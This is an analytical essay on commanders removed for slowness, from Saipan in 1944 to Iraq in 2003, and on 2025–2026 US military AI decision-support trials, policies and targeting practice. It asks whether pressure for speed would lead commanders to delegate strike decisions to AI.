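American forces invaded Saipan, an island in the western Pacific, in June 1944. Lieutenant General Holland Smith of the Marine Corps commanded the troops ashore, which included two Marine divisions and the Army's 27th Division, a former New York National Guard unit under Major General Ralph Smith (no relation). After taking most of the south, Holland Smith lined up the three divisions to attack northward on 23 June, with the Army division in the middle.

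The next day he decided to remove Ralph Smith. He persuaded Richmond Kelly Turner, the admiral in charge of the landing force, and the two went to see Raymond Spruance, the admiral above them both, who authorized the removal. According to *Command Crisis on Saipan* (2025), a messenger brought Ralph Smith the order in the afternoon at his command post. He read it, put it in his pocket and went on directing the battle.

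Holland Smith made two charges. The first was that Ralph Smith had given orders to troops who were no longer under his command. Some of Ralph Smith's men had stayed behind to clear Nafutan Point, at the southern end of the island, and Holland Smith claimed that they had passed to his own control. *Smith Versus Smith*, a chapter of the Army's official history, compares the orders both generals issued on the night of 22 June. Ralph Smith's went out at nine o'clock and Holland Smith's at ten, and the only real difference was that Holland Smith's contained the words "at daylight". Holland Smith's orders never made clear who controlled the troops at Nafutan Point. If Ralph Smith had not issued his own, those troops would have had no instructions in time.

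The second charge was slowness. Holland Smith reported that the 27th Division had begun its attack on 23 June "from 77 minutes to two hours late", though it had only about three miles to march. Three days later he reduced the lower figure to 55 minutes. He added that the division had then advanced so slowly that it exposed its neighbors' flanks and forced him to halt the whole attack.

The division was supposed to advance up a valley that soldiers called Death Valley, with Mount Tapotchau on its left and Purple Heart Ridge on its right. The Japanese could fire on anyone crossing the valley floor from hidden positions on both slopes. On the left, the division had room only for a head-on attack. On the right, it might have gone around the far side of Purple Heart Ridge, but on the evening of 24 June Holland Smith's headquarters still ordered the main effort on the left, after two days of failure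 there.

### The Army's inquiry

Lieutenant General Robert Richardson, the senior Army officer in the central Pacific, appointed a board of five Army officers under Simon Bolivar Buckner to review the removal. It sat from 7 to 26 July and found that Holland Smith had the authority to relieve Ralph Smith and had done so by proper orders. It also found that Holland Smith "was not fully informed" about what the 27th Division was facing, and that the facts did not justify the removal. He had expected the division to overrun the main Japanese defenses quickly and had taken the delay for a lack of aggression.

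The board heard only Army witnesses and saw only Army records, so its verdict in favor of an Army general carries limited weight. Admiral King called its findings one-sided. Its finding that Holland Smith was poorly informed is still convincing, because his headquarters' orders of 24 June show that it did not understand the ground.

Other Army officers were more critical of the division. Major General Sanderford Jarman, who took it over from Ralph Smith, said that unit leaders in the regiment that had started late were hesitant and seemed confused. The two Marine divisions lost more men than the 27th in those two days and gained much more ground. Joseph McNarney, Marshall's deputy, read the board's report and concluded that Ralph Smith had directed his troops reasonably well but had not demanded enough of them. Among other things, McNarney thought they were too reluctant to go around snipers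 and leave them for others. He also thought the work of Holland Smith's staff was below standard. The official history reaches a similar conclusion, that Holland Smith had good reason to be disappointed but that whether the removal was wise "remains doubtful".

The division did not speed up. The fight for Death Valley lasted six more days, even though Marines had taken the summit of Tapotchau on 25 June (Hoffman, *Saipan*, 1950), which should have made the left side of the valley easier to cross. By the end of the fight, a third general, George Griner, had replaced Jarman. According to the U.S. Marine Corps history of the campaign, the division gained 1,400 to 1,800 yards on 2 July, far more than on any day under Ralph Smith. By then the Army troops were out of the valley and the Japanese defenses were giving way, so the change of general explains little of the improvement.

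The removal did damage relations between the Army and the Marines. Ralph Smith urged that no Army combat troops serve under Holland Smith again, and Griner left Saipan saying much the same, even though he owed his command to Holland Smith. Richardson told Holland Smith that he could not push the Army around. In November Marshall wrote to King that relations between soldiers and Marines on the island had gone well beyond healthy rivalry.

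Reporters also took sides. Time's *The Generals Smith* gave the Marines' view that a fast attack loses fewer lives than a slow one because the enemy has less time to do harm. The fighting on Saipan doesn't settle whether they were right, since the Marines attacked over different ground and had already borne the worst of the landing. Time also argued that men would die needlessly if commanders hesitated to remove a subordinate from another service. That fear is reasonable, but the trouble that followed this removal gave the next commander in Holland Smith's position more reason to hesitate.

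Major General Thomas Handy, another of Marshall's advisers, thought both Smiths should leave the Pacific. Ralph Smith took command of another division, which was guarding Hawaii, and then transferred to Europe. Holland Smith rose to command all the Marine ground forces in the Pacific but no longer led the corps he had commanded on Saipan.

### Dowdy's halt at Nasiriyah

Colonel Joe Dowdy commanded the 1st Marine Regiment, one of three infantry regiments that Major General James Mattis's 1st Marine Division took into Iraq in March 2003. The Army's 3rd Infantry Division advanced on Baghdad through the desert to the west, while the Marines took a route farther east that led through or past several towns.

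One of these was Nasiriyah, where two bridges opened the way north. Pritchard's *Ambush Alley* reports that intelligence had led the Marines to expect the defenders to lay down their weapons. On 23 March a separate Marine force, Task Force Tarawa, went in to take the bridges and met fierce resistance. Dowdy's regiment had to pass through afterwards, and it halted outside the town for over a day, according to We Are The Mighty's *That time Mattis fired a commander in the middle of combat*. The delay frustrated Mattis. Dowdy had an obvious reason to wait, since another unit had just been ambushed on the road he was supposed to take, but the halt also held up the vehicles behind him.

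Mattis's superiors then put the attack on Baghdad on hold from 26 March to the end of the month, which delayed the division perhaps four times as long as Dowdy's halt had. According to Mattis in Inside the Pentagon's *Marine General*, his division was about to cross an important bridge over the Tigris when the order came, and he had to call back men who had already taken casualties for the ground.

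By early April Mattis had other complaints. John Kelly, then a brigadier general serving under him, reportedly caught Dowdy dozing. Mattis himself found a captain reading a book on a bulldozer beside a crater in the runway of a captured airfield. The captain said nobody had ordered him to fill it. These stories come from a popular military website, not an inquiry, but they make Mattis's impatience easier to understand because they suggest that the regiment waited for orders.

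### Kut and the removal

On 3 April the regiment was at Kut, about 100 miles southeast of Baghdad, where part of a Republican Guard division was dug in. Dowdy later described receiving conflicting instructions, and the regiment's tasks could easily have conflicted. A Washington Post report of 5 April, which the British anti-sanctions group CASI circulated by email, quoted a Marine officer who said that the regiment's mission included a feint. It was to advance as if attacking, so that Iraqi artillery would open fire and American aircraft could find the guns. A feint required the regiment to look threatening without getting tied down in the town, but Mattis also wanted it to hurry to Baghdad. A commander at Kut could lose men for a position the division did not need if he pushed too hard, or look timid if he held back.

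Accounts of the result also differ. The officer quoted in the Post said the Iraqi guns never fired. We Are The Mighty credits the regiment with drawing Iraqi forces away from the west and opening a way to Baghdad for the other units. The Los Angeles Times' *Marine Commander Relieved of Duties* describes a fierce battle that lasted much of the day and says the Marines at first underestimated the Iraqis.

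Mattis met his officers that day and demanded more speed. The Marines then drove all night with their headlights on, a risk they normally avoided. The next morning, 4 April, Mattis relieved Dowdy of command and asked him to hand over the ammunition for his pistol. Dowdy told the Wall Street Journal that Mattis feared he would kill himself. Colonel John Toolan, a senior officer on Mattis's staff, took over the regiment the same day.

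The Pentagon and the Marine Corps at first gave no reason for Dowdy's removal. A division spokesman then called it "a decision based on operating tempo". Mattis's staff, quoted in Stilwell (2021), *What it means when a Marine Corps officer hands over a sidearm*, described Dowdy as "fatigued beyond normal" and "overly concerned about the welfare" of his men, and said he had not used the regiment's full combat power.

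By Mattis's reasoning, Dowdy's regard for his men was not really protecting them, because a pause would cost more lives later. He thought that if the Marines kept moving, the Iraqis would still be responding to one attack when the next came, and would never form a solid defense. A pause would give them time to form one. Mattis had led Marines deep into Afghanistan in 2001 on the same idea, which the U.S. Marine Corps' *Basrah, Baghdad and Beyond* describes as part of the Corps' official doctrine of fast, deep movement.

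Dowdy disagreed. He thought that putting speed above everything exposed Marines to danger for no good reason. His regiment had one man killed in two weeks of fighting, and a year later he said, "At least I don't have a butcher bill to pay." He believed the single death showed that the regiment was being careful. According to Stilwell, Mattis saw it as a sign that the regiment was not pressing the enemy.

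Mattis knew more about the campaign than Dowdy, who knew his own regiment better. The Marine Corps history describes a "digital divide" in which headquarters had more data than they could use, while regimental commanders knew little about what was happening beyond their own units. Dowdy may not have known on 3 April that the Army was already on the outskirts of Baghdad. Mattis also went around the battlefield with a few men and a cell phone and talked to his commanders face to face, whereas on Saipan Holland Smith had depended on reports.

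### The regiment under Toolan

Toolan described his approach as "close and engage". He immediately ordered more troops and aircraft to the front, and the Marines went up the highway using both sides of the road. One enlisted Marine told the Los Angeles Times he feared the change would mean more casualties.

The faster pace lasted only until the Diyala, the last river before Baghdad on the Marines' side. Planners had expected an easy crossing with many fords, but by the afternoon of 6 April the division had searched about sixty kilometers of river without finding one. On 7 April Mattis was worried about supplies, and the next day he had one day's food and little artillery ammunition. All his regiments had crossed by 8 April. At one place where Dowdy's old regiment crossed, the Iraqis stopped resisting when they saw armored vehicles swimming toward them.

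If Dowdy's regiment had reached the Diyala a day earlier, it would probably have waited there a day longer. The Army sent tanks into Baghdad on 5 April and again on 7 April, and the second time they stayed. So Dowdy's delay did not hold up the capture of the city. It might have mattered in a harder war, and on the morning of 4 April Mattis could not know how soon the Iraqi army would collapse. But because it collapsed so soon, it is impossible to tell whether Toolan's speed saved lives or whether few would have been lost with almost any approach.

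Removing Dowdy did not slow the regiment and, judging by the events of that week, did not harm it, though it upset some of the Marines who had admired him. It ended his career of nearly 24 years, and he left the Corps in May 2004. He was the only senior officer relieved during the invasion, and for years afterward other Marines who had lost commands came to him for advice.

### The length of the delays

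The delays that led superiors to remove these commanders were seldom long by the standards of the campaign. The table adds Harding and Brown, and compares each delay with the time the next commander needed to reach the objective.

| Commander | Delay that superiors complained of | Time under the successors |
|---|---|---|
| Harding, Buna, 1942 | Two weeks with almost no ground gained | Twelve days to take the village, about a month for the whole position |
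| Brown, Attu, 1943 | Five days | About two weeks to finish the campaign |
| Lucas, Anzio, 1944 | One week | Three months to break out of the beachhead |
| Ralph Smith, Saipan, 1944 | One or two hours, then two days of slow advance | Six days to take Death Valley |
| Dowdy, Iraq, 2003 | Over a day at Nasiriyah and most of a day at Kut | Four days to get across the Diyala |

The columns show how little time removing a commander could recover. Even if Ralph Smith's division had started on time, it would still have faced most of a week of hard fighting. The columns measure different things, so they do not show that the new commanders were slower.

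Ralph Smith and Dowdy were slow compared with fellow commanders, not by a fixed standard, and anyone with a map could see they were behind. The Marine divisions beside Ralph Smith had moved ahead while he stayed in the valley, and the Army division to the west of Dowdy reached Baghdad first. In both cases the neighbors had different ground to cross, but a map shows that less clearly than it shows who is behind. Lucas had no neighbor at Anzio. The Germans outpaced him, which took longer to become obvious, and his superiors praised him on the fourth day before they began to complain on the sixth.

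The three officers received different amounts of warning. Lucas kept his corps for almost four weeks after Alexander first complained, while Ralph Smith had one day's warning. Mattis had been unhappy with Dowdy since Nasiriyah, but he relieved him the morning after demanding more speed, when Dowdy's Marines had just driven all night to comply.

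## Speed as a standard in the US military, 2025 and 2026

In 2003 Dowdy's superiors could compare his speed only with that of other human commanders. In 2025 the US Air Force began comparing its officers with computer programs working on the same planning problems. These programs, called decision-support systems, propose or rank options while a human makes the decision. In the trials they were much faster than the officers. The Pentagon has since ordered its offices to measure speed in several ways, but as of October 2026 no officer is publicly known to have lost a command for being slower than a machine.

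### The DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They tested software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. After the first trial, the Air Force claimed that software had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than humans made.

DASH 2, held that summer, was limited to choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. According to the service's official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. The developers first watched crews do the work unaided. At the end, crews with the software competed against crews without it, and the organizers compared their speed and the number and quality of their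 solutions.

The software answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than the unaided crews. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, was more guarded when he spoke to reporters in September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes his figures for courses of action, which are proposed plans that match forces, targets and timing. Human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan. Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's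 *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor for a day when cloud would blind it. He expected that a human would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

Claude's remark and the official claim of equal accuracy can both be true if the human crews also made many mistakes. Neither he nor Henley gave the crews' error rate.

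The time the software saves depends on how long its plans take to check. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans. He finishes in ten minutes, six fewer than a crew working by hand needed. He could finish much sooner by stopping at the first plan that looks sound, but then the other plans would be of little use. Errors like the infrared one are also hard to spot, and an officer in a hurry would be more likely to miss them. In one case, Henley writes, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, a batch of 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 bad ones.

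In the autumn, DASH 3 gave operators from the United States, Canada and Britain the harder task of building whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Six companies and one Air Force team again supplied the tools. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, as saying that the software's recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time. Humans took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

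| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching weapons to targets | Building whole courses of action |
| Human time | 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Software time | About eight seconds for ten plans | Under one minute |
| Human plans judged viable | No figure given | 48 percent |
| Software plans judged viable | On par with humans, by the official account | 97 percent for the best tool |

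All these figures are early and come from the Air Force, which ran the trials and wants to buy such software. They are also not entirely consistent. A 90 percent cut from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, but Ohlund also said the software needed less than one minute, so the two claims may describe different tools or problems.

### How fair the comparison was

The 97 percent is for the best tool in DASH 3, while the 48 percent is for human performance in general. Nobody published the result for the average tool or for the best human crew. Picking the best tool after the test tends to overstate how good the software is, because some of that tool's lead may have been luck. Henley does not say how many crews took part or who judged the plans.

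Ohlund listed several other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience only with Air Force air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training who knew little about electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they were used to. The humans and the software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but only the humans forgot parts of them under pressure.

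The comparison is partly fair, since war does put tired officers in front of unfamiliar problems. But a senior commander would have an experienced staff drawn from all the services, which would probably do better than 48 percent.

Before the trial, the best tool's developers had also reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing so that the software could use them. In war, new information arrives constantly and in no particular format, so someone would have to keep doing this work, and that time would have to be added to the time the tool takes.

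The trial also tested weather poorly, although weather was Claude's example of what had gone wrong in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent it, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs), but a tool could have scored 97 percent without having to work out whether a sensor could see through cloud.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and building courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that units can carry out. If the other 12 steps take several hours, saving 18 minutes on this one hardly changes when the aircraft take off. The saving would matter much more if software sped up the other steps too, as the Air Force intends.

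Even so, the trials measured how long decisions took, which superiors have rarely been able to do. When a destroyer captain anchors in fog, nobody records the practice his crew misses. Decision-support software could keep a precise record of an officer's delay, because it can log when it offered a plan, when the officer approved it and what happened to the target in between. A superior could see from the log that the officer took 19 minutes to approve a plan that was ready after one, but not whether he spent the other 18 discovering that the plan was bad.

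Few commanders were in that position when the trials took place. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2025 that less than 2 percent of its three million people used AI in their jobs. That has been changing quickly, and in June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

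Hegseth set out the policy behind this change in a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders and the commanders of American forces in each part of the world. He wanted an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In the most quoted sentence, he told recipients to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

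In AI research, "alignment" means that a system pursues what its designers or users intend. In that sense, Hegseth was telling the armed forces to accept AI that may sometimes do the wrong thing because going without it is more dangerous. But officials also use "alignment" for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes just before passages on vendors, permits and bureaucratic "blockers", so it could mean only that projects should not wait for everybody to sign off. Hegseth did not define the word. On either reading, he treated failing to act as a worse error than acting wrongly, whereas peacetime officers have complained for decades that mistakes are treated as worse than inaction.

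He was writing about how fast the Pentagon acquires and fields AI, and the measurements he ordered follow from that. The chief digital and AI officer, who runs the Pentagon's central AI office, was to:

- set metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" on seven leading projects
- rank a longer list of AI efforts "by speed and impact" and report on it every month
- measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and base future funding mainly on the results

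A low ranking therefore threatens a project's budget. Hegseth did not mention promotion, performance reports or removal from command. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, covers AI for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). A cycle-time figure for that project might measure how long a headquarters takes to act on what the software finds. If so, a superior could use the figure to judge the officer who runs the headquarters, though Hegseth did not order this.

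Near the end he wrote that his expectations must become "AI fitness standards" for the whole force. The phrase recalls the physical tests that service members must pass, which can end their careers if they fail. But his expectations are for institutions. For example, he expected the Pentagon to install new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and its offices to share data. He set no score for individuals to reach and no penalty for falling short.

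The closest thing to a penalty for commanders was that Pentagon budget officials were to review the funding of any exercise that did not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. A general who planned an exercise without AI could lose funding for it. That would be embarrassing and might be noticed by the people who decide his next post, but it is much less severe than removal.

Hegseth also told offices to approach risk "as if we were at war", while the armed forces had weak procedures for catching errors in their AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results, published on 14 October. Most teams had at least begun to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI.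 Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with those guidelines, three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, and six had identified risks in using it in operations. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

### Delay and decision-making as things to be judged

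A narrower order in September 2026, covering counter-drone equipment that commanders had struggled to get approved, came closer to making individuals answer for delay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Every approval step now has a named owner with a deadline. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

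Before this order, an official who approved a faulty jammer could expect an investigation, while one who never acted on the request could expect no consequences. Under the new rules, both approvals and delays go on record. The rules cover the approval of equipment and do not change how it may be used, so they put no pressure on a commander deciding whether to shoot. Officials can still refuse a request if they give reasons.

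Hegseth has also changed how officers reach the rank of general or admiral. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) describes a Joint Warfighter Evaluation for Army, Air Force and Marine colonels and Navy captains whom promotion boards are about to consider. It is meant to test how they make decisions under pressure in simulated combat. The evaluation originated in a memorandum of 28 May, which Task & Purpose authenticated in *Pentagon creates ‘Joint Warfighting Evaluation’ for general and admiral promotions*.

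The services will test about 2,800 officers in different ways. The Air Force plans a two-hour online analysis and a one-hour simulation for some 1,330 colonels. The Navy will send about 308 captains to the Naval War College to write a paper and play a wargame against a human opponent. In some versions an AI adversary will respond to the officer's moves. These details come from internal plans that Fox News obtained, and the Pentagon had not confirmed them when Military Times reported the announcement.

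An AI adversary could visibly outpace an officer, and evaluators would have a record of it. But so far nobody has said evaluators will score speed, and a candidate who pauses to think may do well. The first tests run from February to June 2027, before boards that meet from July. Stuart Scheller, the adviser in charge, said that ordinary performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion and that Hegseth had not decided how much the test should count.

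If the simulation does come to count for much, it could reduce a problem that runs through the earlier cases. Peacetime promotion favored careful submarine captains partly because nobody could observe how they would behave in war. Scheller makes a similar complaint about officers who are "very good at navigating their careers". But a simulation tends to reward whatever its designers can score, and the submarine force's prewar exercises had taught its captains to be cautious.

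### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The main American rule on how much a human must decide is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, leaving its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Reviewers must check that the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon leaves the people using it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and strike targets without further human action, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that strikes only targets a human has selected.

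The word "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and the directive does not require a human to approve each strike. It deals with weapons and contains much less about software that recommends targets. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it. An officer who accepts a computer's suggested target after a few seconds' thought and orders an ordinary missile strike has not used an autonomous weapon, though he may have exercised very little judgment.

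*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this line is out of date and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and times the strike as a weapon system in its own right. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a related worry in a letter about the planned revision, asking, among other things, how the new text would guard against the risks of acting on targets that decision-support systems recommend (Vincent 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

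President Trump ordered the revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The new version was to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have become public by late October, though the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a September account based on Washington Post reporting, still described the 2023 text as the rule.

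Meanwhile, other American positions were moving toward less human involvement. Fakti also reports that in early September American and Russian diplomats deleted several provisions from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, including one that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The draft is not binding.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human starting each action, and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This passage, in a chapter on the future, is the first publicly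 known argument in American targeting doctrine that being outpaced could justify removing the human from the decision. The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their area, whatever tool they use. They therefore answer for a strike that hits the wrong building and, at least in principle, for one that comes after the target has moved.

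### Who approved targets in the war with Iran

The United States used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran that began in early 2026. According to Fakti, citing the Washington Post, American forces used Anthropic's AI to help find and strike nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". No independent investigator has published a check of this claim. It is plausible, because the directive and the doctrine then in force both assumed that a human would decide, and there is no public evidence of an AI launching a strike on its own.

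The statement does not show how much thought officers gave each approval. Many headquarters approve strikes at once, and planners usually spend months preparing targets before an air campaign, so a rate of one target every 90 seconds does not mean that a single officer had 90 seconds for each. Officers may have studied some of the 1,000 targets for weeks and first seen others that morning. Without the records, it is impossible to know how often officers rejected the software's suggestions, or whether anyone was rebuked for taking too long over them.

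Mistakes, by contrast, drew public attention. A strike on an elementary school next to an Iranian naval base in Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg did not report that AI had suggested that target. Several targeting specialists told Bloomberg they hoped more automation could help prevent such errors, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a human to review. Software would need only seconds for such a check, so its speed can also be used to make targeting more careful.

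Anthropic and the Pentagon had meanwhile quarreled over how far the military could use the company's models. Anthropic insisted that the models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth had asked in his January memorandum for models without limits on lawful military use. The Pentagon said that commanders were making every decision, which in practice was consistent with Anthropic's demand, and the dispute was over who would have the right to change that later.

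### Removals of senior officers

Hegseth and Trump removed an unusual number of senior officers in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Hegseth dismissed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy. Before taking office, Hegseth had said that Brown should go, citing diversity programs. Anews' *Pentagon chief announces new test for promotions to general* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, criticized Hegseth for firing more than two dozen senior officers since he took office and for blocking promotions. She called the news "deeply troubling".

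General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, lost his post during the war with Iran, and the Pentagon gave no reason. He could hardly have been removed for caution in battle, because the chief of staff recruits, trains and equips the Army while other officers command its forces in the field. He probably wasn't removed for resisting new technology either, since he was known for getting drones and new software to Army units faster. Without a stated reason, his removal is a poor comparison to Lincoln's or Marshall's practice of removing commanders in wartime.

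Other officers learn less from a removal when no reasons are given. Every captain in the Royal Navy knew the charge against Byng, and Marshall's generals usually knew that a stalled attack could get them removed. An officer who sees the Army's chief of staff leave without explanation cannot tell what to do differently. He may conclude that the safest course is to please Hegseth, who has said publicly that he dislikes risk-averse officers. Trying to please Hegseth might make the officer act faster, or it might make him ask for instructions more often, which would slow him down.

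Admiral Holsey's departure from U.S. Southern Command is the closest the period comes to a removal for caution. Hegseth announced it as a retirement in October 2025, while American forces were attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Press accounts cited unnamed sources who said Hegseth thought Holsey was not moving quickly or aggressively enough against traffickers. Others said Holsey had raised concerns about the attacks, whose legality many lawyers disputed. If the first account is right, Hegseth pushed out a commander for slowness. If Holsey held back because he doubted that the strikes were lawful, "cautious" is the wrong description, since an officer has a duty not to carry out an unlawful order. The official record doesn't establish whether either was the case, and nobody suggested that a machine had shown Holsey to be slow.

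No officer is publicly known to have been removed for refusing to use AI, overruling it or deciding more slowly than it did. This is limited evidence that officers can safely do these things, because the Pentagon had only begun to field the tools widely and the services explain most removals with phrases such as "loss of confidence". That phrase would cover repeatedly rejecting a computer's recommendations as well as running a ship aground.

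## Would fear of being outpaced lead commanders to delegate to AI?

The claim that fear of being outpaced would push wartime commanders to delegate to AI is still a prediction. It has five steps:

1. In a major war, superiors punish slowness more than they did in peacetime.
2. A commander who decides at human speed will be visibly slower than an enemy or a fellow commander who relies on fast AI.
3. Superiors will blame the commander for the difference.
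4. The commander can remove the difference by delegating to AI, so that no human has to approve each action.
5. The system's mistakes will cost the commander less than slowness would have.

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 33 percent chance of being true. Armed forces might also delegate for other reasons, such as a shortage of operators, so delegation could be likely even if this argument is weak.

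The past cases give fair support to the claim that war makes slowness more dangerous to a career, but it is harder to say how dangerous it becomes. In the first thirteen months of the war with Japan, the Navy relieved 14 submarine captains for poor patrols, while 76 patrols ended without an attack. Even if all 14 captains had just returned from such a patrol, fewer than one in five of those patrols would have led to a removal, in a force later known for its severity.

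### Whether slowness would show

In the Air Force's 2025 trials, software took less than a minute to produce the kind of plan that took human crews about 19 minutes. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) uses an invented example to show how a similar gap could appear between allies. Two teams receive the same surveillance feed but use different settings. One fires as soon as the AI recommends it, while the other waits for a human to review the recommendation, so the strike is late and aircraft waste fuel. NATO officials acknowledged to Kreps that member states do apply different rules about how confident a system must be before anyone acts on it. The officer who waited would look slow beside his ally, much as Ralph Smith looked slow beside the Marine divisions on Saipan.

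How much this matters depends on the type of decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to an April 2026 paper on autonomous weapons by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles or swarms of drones. But he thinks that in a planned strike, which raises questions of legality and escalation, bypassing human judgment is far more dangerous than delay.

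Commanders have lost their posts over delays closer to the deliberate kind, ranging from an hour or two on Saipan to two weeks at Buna. At Anzio, Lucas had to decide whether his corps could go inland without losing its port, and a plan produced in eight seconds would not have settled that. Faster analysis of reconnaissance might have helped him more, since nobody on the Allied side realized for two days that the way inland was nearly undefended. But a decision-support system could have provided that analysis while leaving the decision to him.

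A defender of the argument can reply that small delays add up. Suppose two headquarters each make ten decisions in a row, and each decision has to wait for the results of the last. One headquarters takes a minute to decide and the other takes 20. If carrying out each decision takes no time, the fast headquarters finishes in 10 minutes and the slow one in 200. If the troops need two hours to carry out each decision, the fast headquarters finishes in 20 hours and 10 minutes and the slow one in 23 hours and 20 minutes. A superior might well notice the three-hour difference, but the slow headquarters now takes only about 16 percent longer. The relative difference would be smaller still in campaigns where units need days to move and resupply. It would be largest in air defense, electronic warfare and strikes on mobile launchers, where acting takes little longer than deciding.

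A commander can also decide quickly to wait. A fast system might advise caution, and a log of that advice would give the commander a defense that Lucas and McClellan did not have. There is little evidence on how often this would happen, and some of it suggests the opposite. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise at the U.S. Army War College in which officers training as strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. This was a single classroom exercise, and other models or instructions might have produced a milder answer. Even if a system did recommend waiting, a superior looking at a map would see only that the unit had not moved, and would have to read the log to learn why.

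### Whether superiors would blame the commander

People usually judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the result is the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites several psychological studies that found this. If superiors judge the same way, a commander who loses a chance by waiting will get some leniency that he would not get for bombing the wrong building. Peacetime removals in the Navy fit this pattern. War weakens this leniency, since an enemy can make the harm from waiting obvious, but probably doesn't eliminate it.

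Superiors have sometimes blamed commanders without asking why their units did poorly. Harding was blamed for slow progress at Buna although he had no tanks, and the Navy's weapons office blamed submarine captains for misses that its own torpedoes had caused. A superior in a future war could similarly blame an officer for being slow when the rules of the officer's country required a human to review each target.

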